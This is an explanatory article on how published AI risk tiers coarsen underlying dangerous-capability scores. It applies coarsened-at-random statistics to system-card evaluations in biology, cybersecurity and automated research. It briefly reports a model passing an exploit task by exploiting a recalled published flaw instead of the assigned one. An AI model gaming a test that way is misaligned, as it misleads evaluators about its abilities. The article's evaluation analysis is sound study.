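# Risk tiers as coarsened capability scores: when ratings of dangerous AI capabilities can be taken at face value

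## Capability scores, risk tiers and what evaluators publish

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it on its own. Evaluators run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Most concern biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, or the automation of AI research itself. Developers do much of this testing before they release a model. Outside groups also do some, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular, a security company. The results usually appear in a system card, a long document that the developer publishes with the model.

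A system card reports many numbers, but people often repeat only its one-word ratings. OpenAI rated its new model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026). These ratings refer to tiers. A tier is a range of latent scores, where a model's latent score is its underlying level of a dangerous capability. Tests measure that level only in part. A cut-off is the score that separates one tier from the next.

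A risk tier, like an age given as "forty-something", is what statisticians call a coarse report. It places a value in a set of possible values without giving the value itself. What a reader can infer from the report depends on the coarsening mechanism, the process that determines which set is reported. In the convenient case, called coarsened at random, the probability of a given report is the same for every true value it allows. Whether AI risk tiers come close to this case depends on how evaluators assign them.

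### From latent score to published tier

Let a model's latent score in one area be θ, and let the cut-offs for High and Critical be c₁ and c₂, with c₁ < c₂. If evaluators could observe θ, they could read the rating from it: below High if θ < c₁, High if c₁ ≤ θ < c₂, and Critical if θ ≥ c₂. But nobody can observe θ, and the cut-offs have no units. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the cut-offs in words. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or when it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. Using a single θ for this area is also a simplification, since a model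 could be good at troubleshooting lab work and poor at designing proteins.

So evaluators test stand-ins. OpenAI uses automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, and deep dives, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and laboratory studies. For each scalable evaluation, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a level of performance that suggests the model may have reached a tier. For the High tier in biology, OpenAI assumed that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, and it gave Astra four tests of that skill. It reported each result twice because Astra declined to answer some questions.

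| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Some information is lost before a test is even scored, because the test is only a sample of possible questions and a small sample measures ability imprecisely. Suppose a model would correctly answer exactly 80% of all questions like those in the tacit-knowledge test. On a random 60 of them, the binomial standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or about 5 percentage points, so the model would score between about 70% and 90% in 19 runs out of 20. For the virology test, the standard error near the threshold is about 2.6 points.

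Evaluations also have errors that adding more questions would not fix. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on capability, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more than the testers saw. Scores can also overstate capability. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that one instead. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated Astra's perfect score on the test.

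Marking is itself a kind of coarsening. In the virology test, each question offers four to ten statements, and a response earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one, so an answer with one mistake scores zero, the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. ExploitBench gives partial credit for reaching some of its 16 recognised steps towards running arbitrary code. ExploitGym, a separate set of 869 hacking tasks, gives no partial credit. A model that reliably gets most of the way to an attack would therefore look fairly strong on ExploitBench but very weak on ExploitGym. Averaging then hides which problems a model solved, so two models with the same percentage may have solved quite different ones.

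Reporting only whether a score is above the indicative threshold hides the margin. With refusals counted as successes, Astra beat the virology threshold by 32 points and the tacit-knowledge threshold by 10, and both results count as "above". The meaning of "above" also depends on how evaluators set the threshold. For virology, OpenAI used 31% as an estimate of the 80th percentile among 36 experts, rounded from their 78th percentile of 30.8%. The comparison group for TroubleshootingBench had only 12 people, so a different group could have moved the threshold noticeably. Neither threshold is c₁. Outscoring four out of five experts on written troubleshooting questions is only indirect evidence that a model could help a novice in a real laboratory.

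At this stage, the biology evidence for High consists of four results, with Astra above the threshold on the first, third and fourth tests and below it on the second. If refusals count as failures, Astra is below the threshold on the third test too. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and decides without a formula. It makes what the company calls a holistic judgement on all the available evidence, including how sound each test was, and can ask for deep dives first. Two of the three tests on which Astra scored above the threshold may have become too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones. OpenAI concluded that Astra should "precautionarily" count as High, and added that further laboratory studies might change this.

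The results for the Critical cut-off in biology were more uniform. Astra fell short on all four current tests, which require predictions such as which variants of a viral shell will assemble properly (0.528 against a threshold of 0.600) or how well bat coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 at best, against 0.75). But OpenAI describes most of these thresholds as difficult to set and all of them as preliminary. Three of the four thresholds draw on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

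Judgement mattered even more in cybersecurity. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, supervising for safety but giving it no ideas. Astra broke the browser in 29 hours, but that build turned out to lack some protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the kernel in less than 12 hours. Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's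 verdict of Critical seems reasonable on this evidence, but another panel could have hesitated. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI itself had only declined to rule the tier out, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

In the last step, publication, evaluators tend to leave out the reasons for a rating and their degree of confidence in it. In the detailed biology section of the Astra card, OpenAI writes that it is treating Astra as High, as a precaution, but in the summary at the head of the chapter it writes that Astra "reaches" the High level. Someone who reads only the summary would take the biology and cybersecurity ratings for findings of the same kind, although the biology rating is a precaution based on mixed evidence and the cybersecurity rating is a positive determination.

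### The scales in use in late 2026

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025, defines two tiers, High and Critical, and names none below them. The Astra card repeats the Critical definition for cybersecurity almost word for word. At High, the company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model. At Critical, it must also have them during development. Version 1 included Low and Medium tiers, which OpenAI dropped because they played no part in its decisions. Outsiders now get less detail about capabilities at the bottom of the scale. A commentator in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* regretted the change, having used the four old tiers as a numerical scale from 0.0 to 4.0.

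Anthropic has moved away from a single scale of risk levels. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. It called these AI Safety Levels, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On February 24, 2026, the company rewrote the policy and stopped setting lists of controls for future levels, which it had found too rigid. It still uses the old names for protections already in place. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, which took effect on July 8 and which Anthropic still listed as the latest on December 2. In a 2025 change-log note, Anthropic wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which is a reason to distrust such scales altogether.

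A set of separate thresholds remains. Two of them cover chemical and biological weapons and work much like OpenAI's pair. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model at CB-1 and short of CB-2, a judgement the company held "with some uncertainty". Anthropic does not commit in advance to a pass mark on particular tests. Since 2024 it has asked for an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, so outsiders can see less of how it gets from test scores to a judgement than they can at OpenAI.

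Anthropic's threshold for automated research need not describe any existing model. The company counts it as met if it observes *or expects* AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation and with further acceleration likely. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a system card published the day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a model and the other the direction of the company's research. It would therefore be wrong to record "threshold met" as the score of Mythos 5.2.

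Google DeepMind bases its scale on critical capability levels, the minimum capabilities with which a model could, without protections, open a path to severe harm. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) sets these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. It also added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds in some of these areas. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post the company updated in April 2026, presents them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Each critical level also has an alert threshold below it, meant to signal that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. A model that has reached the alert threshold may therefore still be well short of the critical level, and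 a reader who equates the two will overrate it.

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, they generally define their own measurable, capability-based tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Code therefore brings companies' private scales into regulation without setting a common scale that would make them comparable. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit the Code and California's law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

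### Capability tiers and ratings of overall risk

These tiers all describe what a model could do. Developers also publish ratings of how likely harm is, which account for safeguards and the model's own tendencies. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model in two configurations. Fable is open to everyone and has stricter blocks on biology and hacking, while Mythos has looser blocks and is available to vetted users. The two products share one latent score in each area, but their risk can differ.

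Google assesses inherent risk, which is the risk a model poses without mitigations, separately from residual risk, which is what remains once mitigations are in place. OpenAI likewise writes one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. Anthropic's overall ratings deliberately combine the two. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misaligned models pose little danger, based on claims that their covert abilities are weak and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. Such a rating can change even when capability does not. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

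The two kinds of rating can also diverge for the same models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's account of its models as of July 15, 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A "low risk" rating is thus a poor guide to θ, because it is compatible with either a weak model or a strong model with good safeguards.

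### When only the tier is left

The Astra card gives the four scores, the thresholds and OpenAI's doubts about its own tests alongside the "High" rating. Readers of the card therefore lose little from the coarsening, because they can find most of what the tier leaves out. But rules often depend on the tier alone. OpenAI's duties change when a model reaches High and again when it reaches Critical, however narrowly it does so. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that matters for judging the risk. Comparisons between companies also tend to use tiers, because the underlying tests differ.

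Sometimes outsiders cannot recover the detail. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data for a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is understandable, but it creates a statistical problem. The more AI speeds up research at a company, the more its internal evidence is likely to help a rival, so the amount withheld may itself depend on the capability that outsiders are trying to estimate.

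## When the coarsening of scores into tiers can be ignored

Statisticians faced this problem long before anyone rated AI models. Some smokers report their daily smoking in cigarettes and others in packs, and some questionnaires ask only for a decade of birth. In *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, Heitjan and Rubin (1991) brought rounded, censored, partly categorised and missing data into one model and worked out when an analyst may ignore the coarsening mechanism.

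### True values and reported sets

In their model, X is the true value and Y is the reported set, which must contain X. For a rated AI model, X is the latent score θ. If the High tier runs from c₁ up to c₂, the rating "High" is the report Y = [c₁, c₂). An exact score is a set with one member, and a missing rating is the set of all possible scores. The coarsening mechanism is a collection of probabilities P(Y = U | X = x), one for each true value x and each set U containing x. For each x, these probabilities sum to 1 because there is always exactly one report, counting a missing rating as a report.

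Nielsen (2003), in *Survival analysis with coarsely observed covariates*, illustrates the key condition with smokers. Each person is a non-smoker, a light smoker or a heavy smoker, but some records show only that the person smokes. If light and heavy smokers are equally likely to have this vaguer entry, the analyst can infer from it only that the person smokes. But if heavy smokers are more reluctant to give details, the vague entry is also some evidence that the person smokes heavily.

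Coarsened at random (CAR) is the general form of the harmless case. Data are CAR if, for every report U,

P(Y = U | X = x) = q(U) for every possible x in U.

The number q(U) may differ between reports, but it must be the same for every value inside one report. Otherwise, the data are coarsened not at random. The name "coarsened at random" is a little misleading, because a mechanism with no randomness can satisfy the condition.

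### Why the mechanism drops out of the likelihood

The probability of a report is a sum over the true values that could have led to it:

P(Y = U) = Σ P(Y = U | X = x) P(X = x), with x running over U.

Under CAR, the first factor is the same number in every term, so it comes out of the sum:

P(Y = U) = q(U) × P(X ∈ U).

For a continuous score, the sum becomes an integral and CAR must be defined more carefully, but Nielsen shows that the same kind of factorisation still holds.

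Now suppose an analyst wants to estimate how scores are spread across a year's frontier models. Let α stand for the parameters of the score distribution and ψ for those of the coarsening mechanism. With N independent models and reports U₁ to U_N, the likelihood is

L(α, ψ) = [q(U₁; ψ) × … × q(U_N; ψ)] × [P(X ∈ U₁; α) × … × P(X ∈ U_N; α)].

*Ignorability for Categorical Data* (Jaeger, 2005) calls the whole product the observed-data likelihood. The second bracket alone is the face-value likelihood, which treats each report as if it meant only "the score lies in U". The first bracket is the same for any two candidate values of α, so it cancels when the analyst compares them, and the result is the same whether or not the analyst models the mechanism.

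The second condition for the cancellation is that the parameters α and ψ are distinct, meaning that any value of one can go with any value of the other. A Bayesian also needs independent priors for them. In this invented example, CAR holds but distinctness fails. A share p of a developer's models pass some threshold. The developer withholds each result with probability p, regardless of how that particular model did, because companies with more dangerous models are more secretive in general. Out of 100 models, the developer withholds 30 results and publishes 70, of which 14 are passes. At face value, the estimate of p is 14/70, or 20%. But the full likelihood is p⁴⁴(1 − p)¹²⁶, which peaks at 44/170, or about 26%. The estimates differ because the face-value analysis ignores the rate of withholding, which is also evidence about p.

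When both conditions hold, the coarsening mechanism is ignorable for likelihood and Bayesian inference. The data can then be "validly treated as grouped data" (Heitjan and Rubin), as if someone had fixed the intervals in advance.

### Hearing a report and learning that it is true

Someone who has a single rating in hand may not care about estimating a distribution. They want to know how far to change their mind about one model. Hearing "High" and learning for certain that the score lies between c₁ and c₂ seem to be the same thing, but they justify the same update only under CAR. Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997), in *Coarsening at random*, are the source of this equivalence, and it follows in a few lines from Bayes' rule:

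P(X = x | Y = U) = P(Y = U | X = x) P(X = x) / P(Y = U).

Under CAR, the numerator is q(U) P(X = x) and the denominator is q(U) P(X ∈ U). The q(U) cancels, leaving P(X = x | X ∈ U), which is ordinary conditioning on X being in U. Conversely, if the two updates agree for every possible x in U, then P(Y = U | X = x) must equal P(Y = U) / P(X ∈ U), which is the same for all of them, so CAR holds.

Conditioning on a set of possible outcomes can give a different probability from conditioning on being told that set. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a fair die out of sight and announces either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6". If the roll is 3 or 4, both announcements are true, and the speaker picks one by a fair coin toss. If the announcement is "1, 2, 3 or 4", conditioning on the set gives a 3 probability 1/4. But in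 6,000 rolls, the speaker makes this announcement about 3,000 times. About 1,000 rolls are 3s, and about 500 of those lead to this announcement, so the correct probability is 1/6. The data are not coarsened at random (CAR), because a roll of 1 always produces the announcement and a roll of 3 produces it only half the time.

The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A prize is equally likely to be behind door A, B or C, and a contestant picks A. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens B to show that it is not there, which amounts to reporting {A, C}. Should the contestant switch to C? *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2005) analyzes two versions of the game. In the familiar one, the host always opens a door, never the contestant's and never the one with the prize, and tosses a fair coin if he has a choice. In the other, the contestant has picked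 A only in her own mind when the host offers to make things easier for her by opening a door. He decides whether to open one independently of where the prize is, and tosses a coin to choose between the two doors that don't have the prize.

| | Host avoids the contestant's door | Host does not know her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of report {A, C} if the prize is behind A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of report {A, C} if the prize is behind C | 1 | 1/2 |
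| Probability of A after the report | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Probability of C after the report | 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the standard Monty Hall game, coarsening at random (CAR) fails, and switching doubles the contestant's chance of winning. If the host does not know her choice, CAR holds. She then learns only that the prize is not behind the open door, and switching makes no difference. She sees the same open door in both games, so she cannot tell from the door alone which update is right.

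In the Monty Hall game, CAR fails however the host chooses between doors B and C when the prize is behind the contestant's door, A. Suppose he opens B with probability b in that case. Then the report {A, C} gives door A probability b/(1 + b). At b = 1 this is 1/2, so the contestant can take that report at face value. But such a host opens C only if the prize is behind B, so the report {A, B} reveals where the prize is. A Bayesian who has received {A, C} needs the CAR equality only for that report, whereas a policy of reading every report at face value needs it for all of them. Grünwald and Halpern prove in *Updating Probabilities* that if there are just two possible reports and they overlap, CAR cannot hold for both unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1. Ratings that leave a threshold open have a closely related problem.

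### Three ways a tier can depend on the score

Tiers can be coarsened at random even though they are designed to depend on the score, with stronger models getting higher tiers. "Depends on the score" can mean three different things, and only one of them rules out coarsening at random.

With fixed cut-offs, the tier is a function of the score. Every score from c₁ up to c₂ produces "High" with probability 1, and every other score produces it with probability 0. CAR requires only that this probability be the same for all scores inside the set, which it is. The tier does depend on the score, but that dependence is the information the tier is meant to convey, and the factor P(X ∈ U) already accounts for it. Grünwald and Halpern show that CAR is guaranteed, whatever the probabilities, exactly when no two possible reports overlap. An evaluator who could see θ and applied fixed cut-offs to it would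 therefore satisfy CAR.

In other cases, the precision of a report depends on results that the report includes. Jaeger describes a doctor who gives every patient one test and gives a second test only if the first is positive. The record "negative, second test not done" fits both patients who would have tested negative on the second test and patients who would have tested positive, and both produce it with probability 1. Whether the second result is missing depends on the patient's health, but only through the first result, which is in the record, so CAR holds.

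Farewell, Daniel and Seaman (2021), in *Missing at random*, give a similar example with children's ages. Suppose a clinic records ages to the month in the first year of life, to the half-year in the second, and to the year after that. Entries are less precise for older children, but the precision depends only on the child's year of life, which can be read from every entry. For example, children of 30 and 34 months are both always recorded as two-year-olds.

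Similarly, an AI evaluator might order an expensive laboratory study only if a model passes an automated test, and publish the automated result either way. CAR fails if the evaluator hides that result and readers treat the absence of a study as compatible with any score. It can also fail if the evaluator decides whether to order the study based on an unpublished hunch about how capable the model is.

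The developer's choice of what to report causes problems when it depends on where the score lies within the tier. Suppose, in an invented example, that the High tier contains four equally likely scores, 1 to 4. The developer either publishes the exact score or says only "High", and is more likely to say only "High" the closer the score is to Critical.

| Score within High | Chance of saying only "High" | Probability at face value | Correct probability after hearing only "High" |
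|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

A reader who takes a bare "High" at face value expects a score of 2.5, but the correct expectation is 3.0. The exact scores the developer publishes average 2.0, so a reader who fills each gap with 2.5 gets an overall average of 2.25 instead of the true 2.5. If the developer withheld half the scores at random, the same calculation would give the right answer. The error comes from the link between withholding and the score, since the number of missing scores is the same in both cases. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of research acceleration could cause the same kind of error.

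### Coarsening completely at random

A stronger condition, coarsening completely at random, is often easier to check against a real procedure. It holds when someone fixes several partitions of the scale into non-overlapping pieces, chooses one partition by a method unrelated to the score, and reports the piece that contains the score. If partition i is chosen with probability λᵢ, then for any score x in U, the probability of reporting U is the sum of λᵢ over the partitions that contain U as a piece. That sum is the same for every x in U, so CAR follows. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, compare each partition to a sensor that someone picks without looking at the object.

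Suppose an archivist rates each model on either OpenAI's old scale (Low, Medium, High, Critical) or its current one, which names no tier below High. Suppose also that the cut-offs for High and Critical are the same on both. If the archivist chooses the scale by tossing a fair coin, a Low model and a Medium model each have a 1/2 chance of being reported as "below High", and the report is CAR. If the archivist instead prefers the old scale for models that look close to High, a model reported only as "below High" is more likely to be weak.

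The doctor's tests and the children's ages also count as completely at random in this sense, because each rule divides the possibilities into a single fixed partition, even though the pieces are unequal in size. An older definition, "missing completely at random", is based only on which results are missing. It would exclude the medical example because the first result determines whether the second exists. Jaeger warns that such definitions can lead an analyst to reject ignorability when it holds.

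Some mechanisms are CAR without being completely at random. One example is the host who does not know the contestant's choice, which Gill and Grünwald call the "forgetful quizplayer" in their lecture slides, *Algorithmic + Geometric characterization of CAR (Coarsening at Random)*. His possible reports are {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, and no selection of these divides the three doors into non-overlapping groups. CAR holds because, wherever the prize is, a fair coin decides between the two reports that contain it. With a biased coin, CAR can fail. Gill and Grünwald expect such mechanisms to be very rare in practice, and Jaeger likewise concludes that the completely random version is arguably the most reasonable one to assume. An analyst who wants to assume CAR for overlapping AI ratings should therefore be able to say what the partitions were and how someone chose between them.

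### When CAR is necessary, and when it is not quite enough

CAR and distinct parameters are sufficient for ignorability. Lu and Copas (2004), in *Missing at Random, Likelihood Ignorability and Model Completeness*, asked when CAR is also necessary. Their answer depends on whether the family of score distributions is complete. A family is complete if no function t(X), apart from zero itself, has an average of zero under every value of α. If the mechanism is ignorable, there is some number w(U), the same for all x, such that

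∫ f(x; α) [P(Y = U | X = x) − w(U)] dx = 0 for every α, with x running over U.

Completeness carries over to the distribution of scores within U, so the bracket is zero throughout U. P(Y = U | X = x) is therefore constant on U, which is again the CAR condition.

A single normally distributed score with an unknown mean belongs to a complete family, so the analyst can ignore its coarsening only if CAR holds. Lu and Copas reach a stronger conclusion for a single score that someone either publishes exactly or withholds entirely. If the family is complete, the analyst can ignore the withholding only if it is independent of the score.

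Without completeness, a mechanism can be ignorable although CAR fails. *Missing Data Assumptions* (Little, 2021) includes a case where the mechanism is ignorable although the data are not missing at random. Another example has two test scores, each normal with variance 1, with covariance 1/2 and means μ and μ/2. Once the first score y₁ is known, the second has an average of y₁/2 whatever μ is, so it adds no information about μ. A developer could hide every alarming result on the second test, and an analyst could still estimate μ correctly from the first. But the mechanism is ignorable only for estimating μ. An analyst who ignored it when guessing the hidden scores would guess too low, so anyone who calls a mechanism ignorable without CAR has to say what they are estimating.

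A subtler problem arises when α determines which scores are possible. Jaeger distinguishes weak CAR from strong CAR. Strong CAR requires a report to be equally probable given every value in the set it describes, while weak CAR requires this only for the values in the set that can occur under the hypothesis in question. One of his numerical examples can be restated in tiers. Suppose one model is rated "at most High", another is rated "at least High" and a third gets no rating. One hypothesis is that all models are High. The other is that half of all models are below High and half are Critical.

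At face value, the likelihood is 1 if every model is High, because each report is then certain to contain the truth. Under the split hypothesis it is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4, so the evidence favours "all High" by four to one. But the two hypotheses allow different mechanisms under weak CAR. If every model is High, any model could receive any of the three reports, and the best-fitting mechanism gives each report a probability of 1/3, for a factor of 1/27. Under the split hypothesis, a model below High can only receive "at most High" or no rating, and a Critical model can only receive "at least High" or no rating. The best-fitting probabilities are then 2/3 for the partial rating and 1/3 for none, for a factor of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. Multiplying this by the face-value likelihood of 1/4 also gives 1/27, so the four-to-one advantage disappears even though each hypothesis satisfies weak CAR.

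Distinctness failed because the permitted values of ψ changed with α. Strong CAR restores it by requiring the mechanism to treat High models consistently even under a hypothesis in which there are none. An analyst can also restore it by considering only distributions that make every score possible, such as normal distributions. So the complication will not affect most estimates of an average capability. It matters more to someone asking whether a tier is empty, for instance whether any of last year's models could have been Critical.

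### Reports that leave out the true score

Everything so far assumes that the set contains the true value. Nielsen makes this part of the definition of a coarsening, and Grünwald and Halpern call such observations accurate. If a model is really High but its system card lists it below High, the rating is a misclassification. CAR concerns only the choice among true reports, so it does not cover misclassification.

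The same statement can correctly coarsen a test score and misclassify the ability behind it. On OpenAI's 60-question tacit-knowledge test, for example, a model that would answer 78% of all such questions correctly has roughly a four in ten chance of reaching the 80% threshold. If it does, "at or above the threshold" is a true, coarse description of the test run but is false of the model's underlying ability. Fixed cut-offs guarantee CAR for the quantity the evaluator applies them to, and in practice that quantity is never θ.

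Suppose, again with invented rates, that 20% of models are truly High or above, that testing misses a tenth of these, and that it wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 2.6% of the models rated below High are then actually High or above, and about 18% of those rated High or above are actually below High. Taking the ratings at face value means assuming that both figures are zero. To correct for these errors, an analyst needs estimates of the error rates, perhaps from repeated tests or from what people later manage to do with the models.

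A reader can sometimes avoid the problem by interpreting the tier label as a different set of scores. Astra's High rating in biology, for example, is a precaution, so the score may not lie between c₁ and c₂. Interpreting the rating as "below Critical, and possibly High" gives a wider set, which is more likely to contain the true score but is less informative. An analyst therefore has to write down which scores a published tier allows before applying any of the theory to it.

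### What an analyst may do with ignorable tiers

Even when the mechanism is ignorable, the score distribution can still be unidentified, meaning that more than one distribution fits the reports perfectly, however many there are. Nielsen gives an example with four values and four possible reports, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}, each occurring a quarter of the time. Under CAR, the analyst can infer that each pair has a probability of 1/2, but this holds both when all four values are equally likely and when half the cases are 1 and half are 4. Gill and colleagues showed that maximising the face-value likelihood over all possible distributions determines only the probabilities of the reported sets.

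A mechanism that violates CAR could produce the same four frequencies. For example, the value 1 could be reported as {1, 2} two-thirds of the time, and the value 2 could be reported as {1, 2} one-third of the time. Without further assumptions, we cannot tell from the reports alone whether CAR holds.

Tiers with fixed cut-offs have a similar limit. Suppose an analyst has correct ratings for 40 models: 20 below High, 15 High and 5 Critical. The grouped-data likelihood is

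P(below High)²⁰ × P(High)¹⁵ × P(Critical)⁵.

It is largest when the three probabilities are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The data don't show whether the 15 High models sit just above c₁ or just below c₂. To say more, the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution. If the shape is a normal curve, and units are chosen so that c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1, the best fit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. These figures depend on the assumed curve, and the ratings can't be used to test it. A normal curve has two free parameters and the ratings supply only two independent shares, so the curve fits them perfectly.

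Ignorability permits an analysis based on this likelihood, which uses the order of the tiers only through the cut-offs and never treats the labels as amounts of capability. CAR does not justify coding the tiers as 0, 1 and 2 and taking an average, which is a naive tier statistic. For these 40 models the average code is 0.625. Coding Critical as 10 instead of 2 raises the average to 1.625 but leaves the likelihood unchanged.

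## Refused questions and scores known only as a range

A test score can become coarse before anyone turns it into a tier. When a model refuses a question, the evaluator does not learn whether the model could have answered it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so refusals are common on the biology tests used in danger ratings.

For a single question, let X be 1 if the model would get it right when it tries and 0 if it would not. We record a marked answer as {1} or {0}, and a refusal as {0, 1}. On a test of n questions with R right answers and F refusals, the model would get between R and R + F questions right if it tried them all, so its score is known only as an interval from R/n to (R + F)/n.

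Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general version for any data with missing outcomes. Applied to a test, it starts from

P(right) = P(right | answered) × P(answered) + P(right | refused) × P(refused).

The test results supply every term on the right-hand side except P(right | refused), which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the ends of the interval. These are called worst-case bounds because they assume nothing about why answers are missing. Their width is the share of questions refused, and a longer test does not reduce it. Ten times as many questions would cut the standard error by about two-thirds, but a model that refused 27% of them would still have an interval 27 points wide. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) separates this uncertainty from sampling error for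 that reason.

The statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing answers in the 1950s and gave them up because they were often very conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The bounds are more useful on a test with a pass mark, because even a wide interval can lie entirely above or below the mark.

### Astra's four intervals

OpenAI published both ends of the interval for each of the four tests behind Astra's High rating in biology. The "left out" column is calculated here from those two figures, assuming that no refusal earned credit in the raw score.

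| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

On three of the tests, refusals don't affect whether Astra scores above the threshold. Its lowest possible score is 25 points above the threshold in virology and 12 points above it on TroubleshootingBench, and its highest possible score on ProtocolQA is almost 9 points below it. The tacit-knowledge test is the only one where the threshold falls between Astra's lowest and highest possible scores. So one of the three above-threshold results behind Astra's precautionary High rating depends on how it would have answered the questions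 it refused.

If OpenAI scored the 60 tacit-knowledge questions once, the percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. The 80% threshold is 48 right answers, so Astra falls short only if it would have got fewer than 10 of the 16 refused questions right.

That would require Astra to do much worse on the questions it refused than on those it answered. It got 38 of the 44 answered questions right, or 86.4%, and needed 10 of the 16 refused ones, or 62.5%. If it had an independent 86.4% chance of getting each refused question right, the probability of getting fewer than 10 right would be about 0.3%. With a 50% chance on each, it would be about 77%.

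Suppose Astra could have got 47 questions right, one short of the threshold. Then it refused 9 of the 47 questions it could answer correctly (19%) and 7 of the 13 it could not (54%). So Astra is below the threshold only if it refused questions it would have got wrong at a rate at least 2.8 times as high as the rate for the others. That is possible, but it would mean that the coarsening mechanism, refusal, depends strongly on whether Astra could answer correctly.

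The whole-number counts may be averages over several runs. In the system card for the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports that one of them, Terra, scored 84.1% on what it describes as the same 60-question test, and no whole number of questions out of 60 gives that percentage. If the counts are averages, the results of each run would be worth publishing, because a model may refuse a question in one run and answer it in another. Only the questions it refused in every run would have no answer to score.

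### Failures, successes or left out

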